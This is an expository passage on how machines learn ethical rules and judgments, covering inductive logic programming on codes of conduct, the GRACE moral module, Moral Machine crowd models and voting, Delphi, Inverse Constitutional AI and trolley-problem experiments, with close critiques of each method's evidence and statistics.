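Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini and Francesca Lisi applied inductive learning to company codes of conduct. A code may require staff to be honest with customers, but it rarely specifies which sales talk counts as dishonest. The researchers encoded the clear parts by hand and had a program learn the missing detail from examples.

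They use answer set programming for both parts. The programmer writes rules that describe a problem, and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy all the rules. As in the earlier logic programs, a `not` in a rule allows exceptions.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, give the example of a salesperson who calls a product environmentally friendly when this is irrelevant to what the customer asked. A learning program called XHAIL receives three answers labelled unethical and two labelled acceptable. For each answer, it also has facts about whether the answer is a "sensitive slogan" and whether it is relevant. It works in three steps:

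1. Abduction: it lists the conclusions it has to explain, here that the three answers are unethical.
2. Deduction: it collects the known facts about each of these answers that the programmer has allowed as conditions, and replaces the particular answer with a variable.
3. Induction: it deletes as many conditions as it can while still getting all five examples right.

In under two seconds XHAIL returned this rule:

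`unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not_relevant(V), answer(V).`

The rule is sensible, but the examples do not establish it. All three unethical answers are both sensitive and irrelevant, and both acceptable answers are neither, so a rule against all sensitive slogans or a rule against everything irrelevant would fit equally well. Each of these rules is also shorter, so XHAIL should have returned one of them, given the preference for fewer conditions. To show that both conditions matter, the trainer would need one acceptable answer that is sensitive but relevant and another that is irrelevant but not sensitive.

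XHAIL needs all its examples at once. For a customer-service chatbot, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, 2019) used ILED, a program that revises its rule as cases arrive. The first answer makes an unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight. The trainer labels it unethical, and ILED produces a rule that classifies every answer as unethical. The second answer is acceptable and backed by evidence, so ILED narrows the rule to answers without evidence. The trainer labels a third answer unethical when it exploits the customer's emotions and spreads a false belief, but accepts a fourth that exploits emotions without spreading a false belief. ILED then adds a clause against spreading false beliefs.

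At that point the rule contains nothing about emotions, although one aim of the exercise was to teach the chatbot not to manipulate customers by frightening or saddening them. The trainer had just labelled an answer that exploits emotions as acceptable. Because these programs treat each property as either true or false, `exploitEmotions` cannot distinguish a touching advertisement from a cruel one. GenEth would let an ethicist score the two differently.

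Dyoub and colleagues had tried ILED only on a small set of invented examples and planned to test it in real chats. In their survey of earlier work, they mistakenly describe MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum of duties. Anderson and colleagues had rejected weights and used clauses instead.

### Feedback that comes with a reason

In a more recent design, people give reasons as well as verdicts. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes surrounding an AI agent with modules that control what it may do. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible, the agent chooses among them, and a guard blocks anything else. The moral module stores rules of the form "if this fact holds, do that", along with a ranking that determines which rule applies when two conflict.

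The module can acquire and revise rules from feedback on cases. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy chatbot that starts with two handwritten rules: protect private data, and, with higher priority, follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the privacy rule applies, and the chatbot does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds the rule "if harm is foreseeable, report it" and ranks it above the privacy rule, which had applied in this case.

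The patient then sends the same message but asks the chatbot not to intervene. The new rule requires a report, and the rule about wishes forbids one. The module has learned from one piece of feedback that safety outweighs privacy, but not whether safety outweighs the patient's wishes, so it permits either course and leaves the choice to the agent.

The result can also depend on incidental details of the first case. The module ranks a new rule above every rule that applied when the adviser objected, including rules that did not cause the mistake. If the first message had also asked the chatbot not to mention the patient's family, the rule about wishes would have applied too. The module would then have ranked reporting above wishes in general, and would have required a report after the second message.

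The adviser tells the module what it should have done and why, and the module records this as a rule. This differs from induction in the Andersons' sense because the module doesn't have to search for a rule that fits the verdicts. By naming the reason, the adviser removes much of the underdetermination. But if Mikhail is right that people cannot always state the principles they follow, an adviser may give the wrong reason for the right verdict and so teach the module the wrong rule.

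An earlier version of the design, described in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), started with no rules. In the paper's example, a delivery robot must cross a narrow bridge. Someone is drowning, but the robot can reach them only by pushing another person off the bridge. If the robot has learned a rule about each person but not which rule takes priority, it picks one at random. If it waits and a judge says it should have rescued the drowning person, it ranks rescue first from then on.

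If another judge later says the opposite, the ranking puts each rule above the other, so the rules defeat each other and the module can no longer derive either duty when both people are in danger. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* reports the first working version, in a simulated grid of land, water and bridges. A program with fixed rules acted as the judge, so the robot never received contradictory feedback. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept programs, one for language models, and plan to study how well the design incorporates advice from real people.

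### What each method needs

| Method | Cases in the published example | Who supplies the features | If verdicts contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | 4 of 18 possible | The team, in advance | No rule fits |
| GenEth | 6 for assisted driving | An ethicist, case by case | The ethicist adds a feature, widens a scale or changes a verdict |
| XHAIL | 5 | The programmer, in advance | No rule fits |
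| ILED | One at a time | The programmer, in advance | No revision fits |
| GRACE | One for each new rule or ranking | The adviser, as reasons | The ranking can become circular |

These systems needed few cases because people supplied much of the information in other ways. MedEthEx could learn from four patients because its designers had reduced every patient to one of 18 combinations. GRACE can learn from one case because the adviser states the rule. GenEth needs the least preparation, but an ethicist has to take part throughout.

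None of these methods can learn from disagreement among experts. If three ethicists would accept a refusal and two would challenge it, the program must still be given a single verdict, so its data don't record the split. GenEth can help locate the dispute by showing whether the ethicists differ about which features matter, how strongly they are present or how much they weigh. Anderson and Anderson say that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Relying on expert agreement also limits these methods to narrow domains that a few specialists have already discussed. Researchers who collect verdicts from thousands of lay people cannot expect unanimity on any case, so they need methods that can learn from a divided vote.

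## Learning from the verdicts of large crowds

When thousands of people judge the same case, some permit an action that others forbid. GenEth would report this as a contradiction for an ethicist to resolve. Researchers who work with crowds instead fit models that predict how likely a person is to choose each option. If 70% of people prefer one option, a well-fitted model gives that option a probability of about 0.7.

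### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of such verdicts comes from the Moral Machine, an online game hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each session has 13 dilemmas. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the player decides whether it stays on course or swerves. Either choice kills one group and spares another. The groups can contain any mix of 20 kinds of character, including a girl, an old man, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or against the light. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) reports a total of roughly forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries.

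Some dilemmas mix the characters at random. Others contrast the groups in one of six ways: humans versus animals, more versus fewer characters, young versus old, fit versus fat, female versus male, or high versus low status. The table gives results for pairs of pedestrians with no crossing signal, as tabulated in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019).

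| Choice | Spared the first by swerving | Spared the first by staying on course |
|---|---|---|
| Boy or old man | 83% | 93% |
| Man or dog | 79% | 83% |
| Criminal or dog | 44% | 52% |
| Woman or man | 51% | 81% |
| Male athlete or large man | 45% | 82% |

In every row, more people spared the first character when doing so didn't require the car to swerve. The figures in the first row fell to 64% and 72% when the boy was crossing against the light and the old man was crossing legally. In Agrawal and colleagues' final model, some of the largest weights favour humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and people who cross legally.

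The players chose to visit the website, so they are not a representative sample of any country. All the dilemmas also resemble the switch case, because neither group's death is a means of saving the other. The data therefore can't show whether people follow the means condition, and a model fitted only to these verdicts can't learn it.

### Predicting a choice from weights

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, describe each option by the features of the characters it spares. A female doctor, for example, counts as both female and a doctor. The utility of an option is a weighted sum:

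`u(option) = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ...`

Here f1 is the number of spared characters with the first feature, and w1 is the weight that the respondent gives to that feature. The difference between the two utilities determines the probability of swerving:

`P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(swerve) − u(stay)))`

Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5. Suppose the car is heading for two old men who are crossing legally, and swerving would kill a girl who is crossing against the light. With invented weights, the calculation looks like this:

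| Feature | Weight | Swerve: spares two old men | Stay: spares the girl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Young | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Old | −0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Crossing against the light | −0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility | | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The difference is 0.3, so the probability of swerving is 0.57. If the girl were crossing legally, staying would be worth 1.6 and the probability of swerving would fall to 0.40. A respondent who respected old age, with a weight of 0.2 instead of −0.4, would swerve in the original case with probability 0.82.

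Anderson and colleagues had rejected weighted sums because no positive weights could fit two of their four medical verdicts. Kim and colleagues' model doesn't have to fit every verdict, because it predicts the probability of each choice. Someone making a choice with a predicted probability of 0.4 doesn't refute the model, which predicts that people will make such choices 40% of the time.

The model has 18 features, and 13 verdicts are too few to estimate 18 weights for one person. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that each person's weights vary around the average for a group, such as a country, and estimate the personal weights and the group average together. If a person has given few verdicts, their estimated weights stay close to the group average. More verdicts can move them further from it. The model also estimates which weights tend to be high or low together. For instance, people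 in a culture that values infants highly probably value pregnant women highly too.

To test this, the researchers fitted the model to each respondent's first eight verdicts and predicted the other five. The predictions improved as the group grew from 4 people to 128, and they were more accurate than those of three simpler models. One of those models treated each respondent separately, so a larger group did not improve its predictions. In a separate sample of 1,727 American respondents, people took longer over dilemmas for which the model's prediction was close to 50%. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model captures how people weigh the options, although people might also answer more slowly when a picture has more characters to look at.

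### From individual weights to one decision

A car cannot act on a probability of 0.57 without some rule for choosing. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that makes the choice. They intended it only for emergencies in which every technical way out has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter. It works in four steps:

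1. Collection: people choose between pairs of options. The researchers used 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people.
2. Learning: the program fits a separate set of weights to each person's choices, using a formula much like Kim and colleagues'.
3. Summary: it averages the weights over all the voters.
4. Decision: in an emergency, it calculates each option's utility from the average weights and picks the highest.

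The averaging happens in advance because a car with failing brakes has no time to consult 1.3 million models.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule makes little difference once a single set of weights represents the crowd, even though voting rules often disagree about the winner. The option with the highest utility wins, possibly in a tie, under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike and never penalizes an option for gaining support.

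The proof applies only after the averaging, which can itself change the result because it gives more influence to people with extreme weights. Suppose two voters favour option A by 1 point of utility each and a third favours B by 3. The system picks B, which is ahead by a third of a point on average. But the individual models predict that each of the first two voters would choose A with probability 0.84, while the third almost never would. A would therefore win a vote with about 56%.

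Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure only the effect of averaging, not how accurately the individual models represent the voters, and the data contain only about 14 choices per voter. In a simulation of 20 voters with known weights, the learned weights picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per voter and 92.4% after 100.

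Noothigattu and colleagues also admit that Moral Machine players may be poorly informed or may answer carelessly. They point to a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff acted as the voters. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted about 90% of their choices.

The weights predict choices but don't measure worth. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point about a system that used the preferences of 289 online workers to break ties in allocating kidneys. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, society doesn't necessarily value the young patient nine times as much, because nearly everyone might have the same slight preference.

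A single average also hides differences between countries. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) fits one model per country and applies voting rules to the models' choices over a series of decisions. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still represents each country by 24 weights fitted to the same data.

### Finding what the weights miss

Agrawal and colleagues used 15,226,477 decisions about pedestrians to study what a weighted sum leaves out. Their starting model had a utility for each kind of character and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6% of the choices in dilemmas held back for testing, while a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters predicted 76.8%. The network had evidently found patterns that the simple model missed, but nobody could identify them from its parameters.

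Researchers usually improve a model by examining the cases where it differs most from the data, but with millions of dilemmas, many of the largest differences are flukes. In the case with the largest difference, more than 99% of 649 respondents let the car kill four people to spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did so. The network had predicted 17% for that case, which was much more plausible than the observed figure.

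The researchers therefore compared the simple model with the network:

1. They listed the dilemmas on which the two disagreed most.
2. They looked for something that these dilemmas had in common and added it to the simple model as a new feature.
3. They refitted the simple model and repeated the process until the two performed almost equally well.

The first list contained many dilemmas in which the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve to hit an animal crossing legally. Most people swerved, but the simple model often predicted that they would let the person die, because the two penalties together outweighed the difference between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added to the model a general preference for humans over animals, then one for the young over the old, and later some combinations of features.

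| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Utilities of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| With the six contrasts added | 76.0% |
| After four rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is an upper limit on accuracy, because anyone who predicts a single answer for each dilemma must be wrong about the people in the minority. The four rounds raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, or about one decision in eighty. But a standard statistical method that started with 1,562 features and discarded the weak ones reached only about 76%, so looking where the network disagreed was more effective than trying many combinations.

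One of the new features was an exception to the preference for humans over animals. After the researchers added that preference, the model made errors in cases involving criminals, so they gave criminals a separate term. They then checked this with people recruited online, who chose to save a criminal over a dog 9 to 24 percentage points less often than other people over a dog.

They also concluded that people blame children less than adults for crossing illegally. In the Moral Machine data, when the car was heading for a boy crossing illegally, 64% of people spared him over an old man. When each of the two had an adult beside him, the figure was 52%. The follow-up experiment found a significant difference in three of four such comparisons. However, the percentages in the supplement differ in the opposite direction, perhaps because someone swapped two column headings.

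As with GenEth, a person had to name each missing feature. The network only indicated which dilemmas to look at.

### Delphi

All these models can judge only dilemmas built from a fixed list of features. Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, accepts any short description in English. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. They started from a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained on common-sense questions. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

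The Norm Bank combines four earlier datasets, but it contains fewer separate verdicts than entries because the researchers used templates to produce many entries from others. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the claim that doing so is rude, and labelled the new version false. They also rephrased situations as questions. The judgments came mainly from educated white Americans working online.

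Delphi predicts verdicts but doesn't give a rule for them. It may add that an act is "rude" or "dangerous", but these words are part of the verdict and don't identify the features of the situation that produced it. To look for those features, the user can only change the description and see whether the answer changes. Unlike GenEth, Delphi has no rules with clauses that an engineer could trace back to particular cases.

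A later journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi agrees with crowdworkers on 92.8% of unseen examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi because it had learned from the same collection, while the other two models received no examples. With 30 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 82.8%. The newest model in the comparison, GPT-4, is several generations old, so the results can't show that Delphi would beat a current model.

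Delphi's errors often involve a weak excuse or an unusual quantity. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi has difficulty with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. Jiang and colleagues cite genocide "if it creates jobs" as a query that exposes mistakes people rarely make. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay but spending $15 billion wasteful.

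Delphi also makes errors about places and groups that its training data cover poorly. For example, it called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find the practice offensive. The researchers tested it on 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore come from Delphi treating a statement about rights as a description of how people actually live.

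The public sent Delphi more than four million queries. Within days of its release, users had drawn racist and sexist answers from it, and its makers added a disclaimer and then terms that users had to accept. The researchers later collected corrected answers to 78,131 of the queries and used them to train a new version, Delphi+, which denied rights 0.7% of the time, down from 1.3%.

The journal article on Delphi is more cautious than the preprint. The preprint presents Delphi as a step towards teaching machines "moral sense" and says it predicts the "correct" judgment 92.8% of the time. The journal article keeps the figure but describes it as agreement with crowdworkers' labels. It calls Delphi a system for predicting the judgments of US participants and says the system isn't ready to be an authoritative guide for people's decisions.

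The article also adds a second system, Delphi-Hybrid, which combines Delphi's predictions with written rules. It works as follows:

1. It splits a description into parts and paraphrases it. "Mass genocide for greater good" yields "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. Delphi judges each version and each part.
3. Another language model infers likely consequences, and the program applies rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill".
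4. The program marks pairs of judgments that conflict and searches for a set that keeps as many judgments as possible, giving some more weight than others, while avoiding conflicts.
5. The majority of the remaining judgments becomes the verdict.

Delphi judges the full phrase about genocide neutral, but the hybrid returns a negative verdict. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the public and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Readers can see which judgments and rules led to the hybrid's verdict, but the rules came from Gert's philosophy and were not learned from the crowd. The researchers mention double effect as a rule that psychologists have proposed, but did not build it in.

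### Turning preferences back into written principles

Other researchers have tried to recover written principles from people's choices. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers use its judgments for training. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this. They start with pairs of texts and a record of which one people preferred, and search for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce those choices. In symbols, they look for the constitution c that does the following:

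`maximize agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c`

Here p_o stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that model M makes when it follows c. Most of their data concern the quality of chatbots' answers and not moral dilemmas, but the method could be applied to any choice between two descriptions. It has five steps:

1. Generation: a language model sees one pair and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
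2. Clustering: the program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. Sampling: it keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. Testing: a language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. The program counts how often the principle gives the right answer, the wrong answer or none.
5. Filtering: the program discards principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by right answers minus wrong ones and keeps the top n.

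Without the testing in steps 4 and 5, results fell on every dataset, and they were no better than chance where the choices went against the model's own preferences. The testing is needed because a language model can easily propose a plausible reason for a single choice, but that reason may fail on the next one.

The main test with human data used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by four people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, already agreed with most of these judgments, so a constitution could hardly improve its score. The researchers therefore reversed every recorded choice, extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. The model agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. With 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%.

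The principles clearly captured some of the information about the choices, but not all of it. Because there were only two possible answers, reversing all of the model's default choices would have scored about 73% on the smaller test and 66% on the larger. The single instruction "pick the worse answer" could therefore, in principle, have scored higher than the constitution.

The result also depends on which model applies the principles. GPT-3.5, an older model, did no better than chance on the reversed data when given the same constitutions. A principle in English has to be interpreted, so its verdicts can vary between models, while a rule from inductive logic programming gives the same verdict on any computer that runs it correctly. Current models have surpassed the ones tested and would probably follow the principles more reliably, but how they interpret the principles would still affect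 the verdicts.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, so their method is still subject to underdetermination. Two principles that give the same answer on every pair get the same score in step 4, so the ranking cannot separate them.

The method can also describe disagreement between groups. The researchers extracted separate constitutions from the choices of two groups born in different regions. One group's constitutions favoured concise answers, while the other's often favoured more detail. Each group's constitutions worked better on its own choices than on the other group's. But this test used the same choices that had produced the principles, because there were too few to hold any back.

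The extracted principles include some that hardly anyone would defend. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" correctly predicted 57.1% of the choices it applied to in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. Findeis and colleagues doubt that annotators consciously follow such a principle, and they stress that a principle can match people's choices without having caused them. A developer who trained a new model on the unedited list would be teaching it to give overly long answers, but because the principles are written down, someone can at least notice this one and delete it first.

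## Testing what a learned rule has captured

GenEth's rules matched 88% of the ethicists' answers, but other rules might have matched those answers just as well. To find out which of two rules people follow, researchers need cases on which the rules disagree.

### Eight cases and a trapdoor

Suppose a program has human verdicts on eight cases. People forbid the action in four of them, where the agent saves several people by pushing someone into danger, as in the footbridge case. They permit it in the other four, where the agent turns a danger towards someone without pushing anyone, as in the switch case.

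| Cases | People's verdict | "No harm as a means" | "No pushing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pushes, with the harm as a means | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Four diversions, with the harm as a side effect | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Trapdoor | Not yet known | Forbidden | Permitted |

Both rules score 8 out of 8, and a million more cases of the same two kinds would leave them tied. Setting some of the cases aside for testing wouldn't separate them either, because both rules would get those right too.

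In the trapdoor case, the agent presses a button that drops a man from the footbridge into the trolley's path. His body stops the trolley, so the harm is a means, but nobody pushes him. Suppose that whichever rule people follow predicts each person's verdict with 90% reliability, and that three out of four people forbid the act. The probability of their answers is then:

- 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0729 if people follow "no harm as a means";
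- 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009 if people follow "no pushing".

Dividing 0.0729 by 0.0009 gives 81, so if the two rules seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds now favour "no harm as a means" by 81 to 1. Each vote to forbid multiplies the odds by 9, and each vote to permit divides them by 9. Votes on the original eight cases don't change the odds, because both rules give those votes the same probability.

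The result depends on the assumed reliability. At 60%, the same four answers would give odds of only 2.25 to 1. The calculation also compares only the rules that someone thought to include. Two others fit the eight cases equally well. One forbids any act that involves a push or uses harm as a means, and the other forbids only acts that do both. The trapdoor case can't distinguish the first of these from "no harm as a means", since both forbid the act. Distinguishing them requires a case where the agent pushes someone as a side effect, such as by knocking a man off a narrow bridge while running to reach the switch.

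### The switch, the footbridge and the loop

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) collected verdicts on moral cases from about 5,000 visitors to a website. The visitors came from 120 countries, but mostly from English-speaking ones. The researchers used only each person's first answer in their main comparisons, to prevent one case from influencing the next.

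In their versions of the standard cases, 89% of respondents permitted turning the train and 11% permitted shoving the man off the footbridge. The researchers pointed out that at least three principles would explain this difference. People might object to using a harm as a means, to creating a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one, or to direct physical contact.

Two cases were meant to differ only in whether the harm was a means. In the Loop case, which Pereira and Saptawijaya later put into a logic program, Ned can throw a switch that sends a train into a heavy man, whose body will slow it down. In the other case, Oscar can throw the same kind of switch, but a heavy object behind the victim will slow the train. Of the respondents, 56% judged Ned's act permissible and 72% judged Oscar's permissible. This difference of 16 percentage points is in the direction that double effect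 predicts, but it is much smaller than the 78-point difference for the standard pair.

The last two columns compare the doctrine with a simple ban on pushing by the share of respondents whose verdict each rule predicts.

| Case | Permitted by | Double effect | "No pushing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Footbridge | 11% | 89% | 89% |
| Loop (Ned) | 56% | 44% | 56% |
| Heavy object behind the man (Oscar) | 72% | 72% | 72% |
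| Average | | 73.5% | 76.5% |

The ban on pushing predicts more verdicts than double effect does, but it treats Ned and Oscar alike, so it can't explain why people judged them differently. Double effect explains the direction of that difference but gets the majority verdict on Ned wrong. An engineer who chose between the rules by accuracy alone would choose the ban on pushing, which doesn't capture how people's verdicts change when harm is used as a means.

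Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite this experiment as evidence that people's choices "adhered to" double effect. The majority did so in every case except the Loop, an exception that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge when they introduce triple effect.

### Means, contact and personal force

*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) tested three principles separately. In the study, 332 people rated acts and omissions from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Six pairs of cases varied whether the agent acted or let the harm happen, six varied whether the harm was a means, and six varied whether the agent touched the victim. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the ratings differed significantly in the predicted direction.

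| Difference within the pair | Average gap in ratings | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Action or omission | 0.89 | 0.26–1.69 |
| Means or side effect | 0.46 | 0.24–1.12 |
| Contact or no contact | 0.47 | 0.10–1.07 |

One of their cases closely resembles the trapdoor example. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a boxcar, which saves five people. Respondents rated this 0.50 points lower than a case where a lever diverts the boxcar and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it. They rated pushing the man by hand another 1.07 points lower than Evan's act. The means condition therefore lowered ratings even without any pushing, but physical contact lowered them about twice as much.

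In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested which aspect of physical contact affects moral judgments. People in New York and Boston each judged one of four footbridge cases, in which the agent pushes the man by hand, pushes him with a pole, opens a trapdoor with a nearby switch, or opens it from a distance. They rated using a pole no more acceptable than using hands, and the distant switch no more acceptable than the nearby one. But they rated the nearby switch significantly more acceptable than the pole. The researchers attributed this difference to "personal force", meaning that the agent's own muscles produce the force that acts on the victim.

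They then regrouped 19 cases from the 2006 experiment by personal force instead of contact. This fills all four combinations that the worked example needs. The average ratings, on the same scale from 1 to 7, were:

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |

A rule that bans only pushing would predict low ratings throughout the right-hand column, but pushing as a side effect got the highest rating of the four. "No harm as a means" fits the ratings better, since both averages for means fall below 4 and both averages for side effects are above it. But using a harm as a means lowers the rating by 0.67 points without personal force and by 1.61 with it, and a rule that returns only "permitted" or "forbidden" can't express that difference.

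In a new experiment, Greene and colleagues found no significant difference between the Loop case and its counterpart with a weight behind the man. They attribute the earlier difference to wording, since Hauser and colleagues call Ned's victim a "heavy object" but don't describe Oscar's that way. They may be right, but their null result is weak evidence. With 152 people judging one case and 74 the other, a standard test has only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They report a 97% chance, but they calculated it for a threshold of p < 0.95 instead of the usual 0.05.

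People's explanations aren't enough to establish which rule they follow. When Cushman and colleagues asked respondents to justify rating one case above another, 81% of the justifications for action and omission named a difference that could account for the ratings, compared with 60% for contact and 32% for means and side effects. In Hauser and colleagues' data, three of the 23 usable justifications for judging Ned and Oscar differently were adequate. An adviser to a system such as GRACE would therefore often fail to give an adequate reason for a verdict based on the means condition.

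Cushman and Young (2011) propose that whether harm is a means or a side effect first affects people's non-moral judgments of what an agent caused and intended, and that their moral verdicts follow from those judgments. People may therefore not be applying a moral rule about means. If so, a program could learn "no harm as a means" from the verdicts and still fail on cases where something else changes how people see the agent's intentions.

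### Pooled results and other countries

Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, pooled 101 studies with 24,058 participants. For studies that asked for a yes-or-no verdict, the pooled odds ratio was 2.18 when neither case involved personal contact. Hauser and colleagues' matched pair gives a similar ratio of about 2.0, since the odds of permitting Oscar's act are 72 to 28, or 2.57, and the odds of permitting Ned's are 56 to 44, or 1.27.

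Feltz and May print a ratio of 19.48 for studies where the agent touched the victim only when the harm was a means. This appears to be a misprint, because its logarithm, 2.97, lies outside their confidence interval of 1.50 to 2.45. A logarithm of 1.97, which gives a ratio of about 7, would fit the interval and their other statistics. With either ratio, most of the contrast between the standard cases disappears without contact, but some remains.

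They also list four studies of the Loop case and its counterpart. Two found differences of 14 and 16 points. The other two found no difference, with 89% permitting both acts in one and 77% in the other. They think the studies that missed the effect were probably too small. One explanation they consider is that contact may help people notice that the agent is using someone, much as open eyes help a person see that something is red. Calling Ned's victim a "heavy object" might also help people notice this. If so, the wording that Greene and colleagues criticize would make the means condition easier to notice instead of imitating its effect.

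Bago, Kovacs and colleagues ran the largest replication of Greene and colleagues' experiments, reported in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022). They recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries but excluded 80.6% of them from the main analysis, most often because they already knew such dilemmas. Participants in all three country groups (Eastern, Southern and Western) judged an act less acceptable when it involved personal force.

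The researchers also tested whether personal force matters more when the harm is a means. They report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, like the figure of 81 in the worked example. For the trolley cases, the factor in favour of this interaction was about 150 billion in Western countries, 9.4 in Southern ones and 0.6 in Eastern ones. The Eastern result is slight evidence against the interaction, but it is too close to 1 to be conclusive. After exclusions, the Eastern group had only 323 people, compared with 2,971 in the Western group.

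*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 people's answers from a section of the Moral Machine website. On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72% in the Loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country. The absolute figures fit double effect much less well than the order does. Double effect permits the sacrifice only in the switch case, so it predicts 81%, 28% and 49% of the answers in the three cases, an average of 53%. A rule that always sacrifices the one would predict 68%.

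Part of the gap between 51% and Hauser and colleagues' 11% may come from the question. Awad and colleagues asked what the man in the picture should do, not whether the act was permissible. Also, about a third of their respondents were young, college-educated men.

Smaller studies suggest that how people rank the cases varies less across cultures than how much they approve of each act. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, found that both English and Chinese participants were more willing to flip the switch than to push, but the Chinese participants were less willing to flip it. Replacing death with an injury that had no lasting consequences made no detectable difference in the English sample. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, describes a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua were less in favour of sacrificing one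 person for the greater good than Canadians were. A rule fitted to one country's verdicts may therefore rank acts correctly elsewhere but draw the line between permitted and forbidden in the wrong place.

### Verdicts about robots

The agents in Hauser, Cushman and Greene's cases are people. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) report what they describe as the first comparison of moral judgments about human and robot agents, based on two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants held a stronger expectation that a robot would sacrifice one for the good of many than that a person would, and they blamed the robot more for failing to do so.

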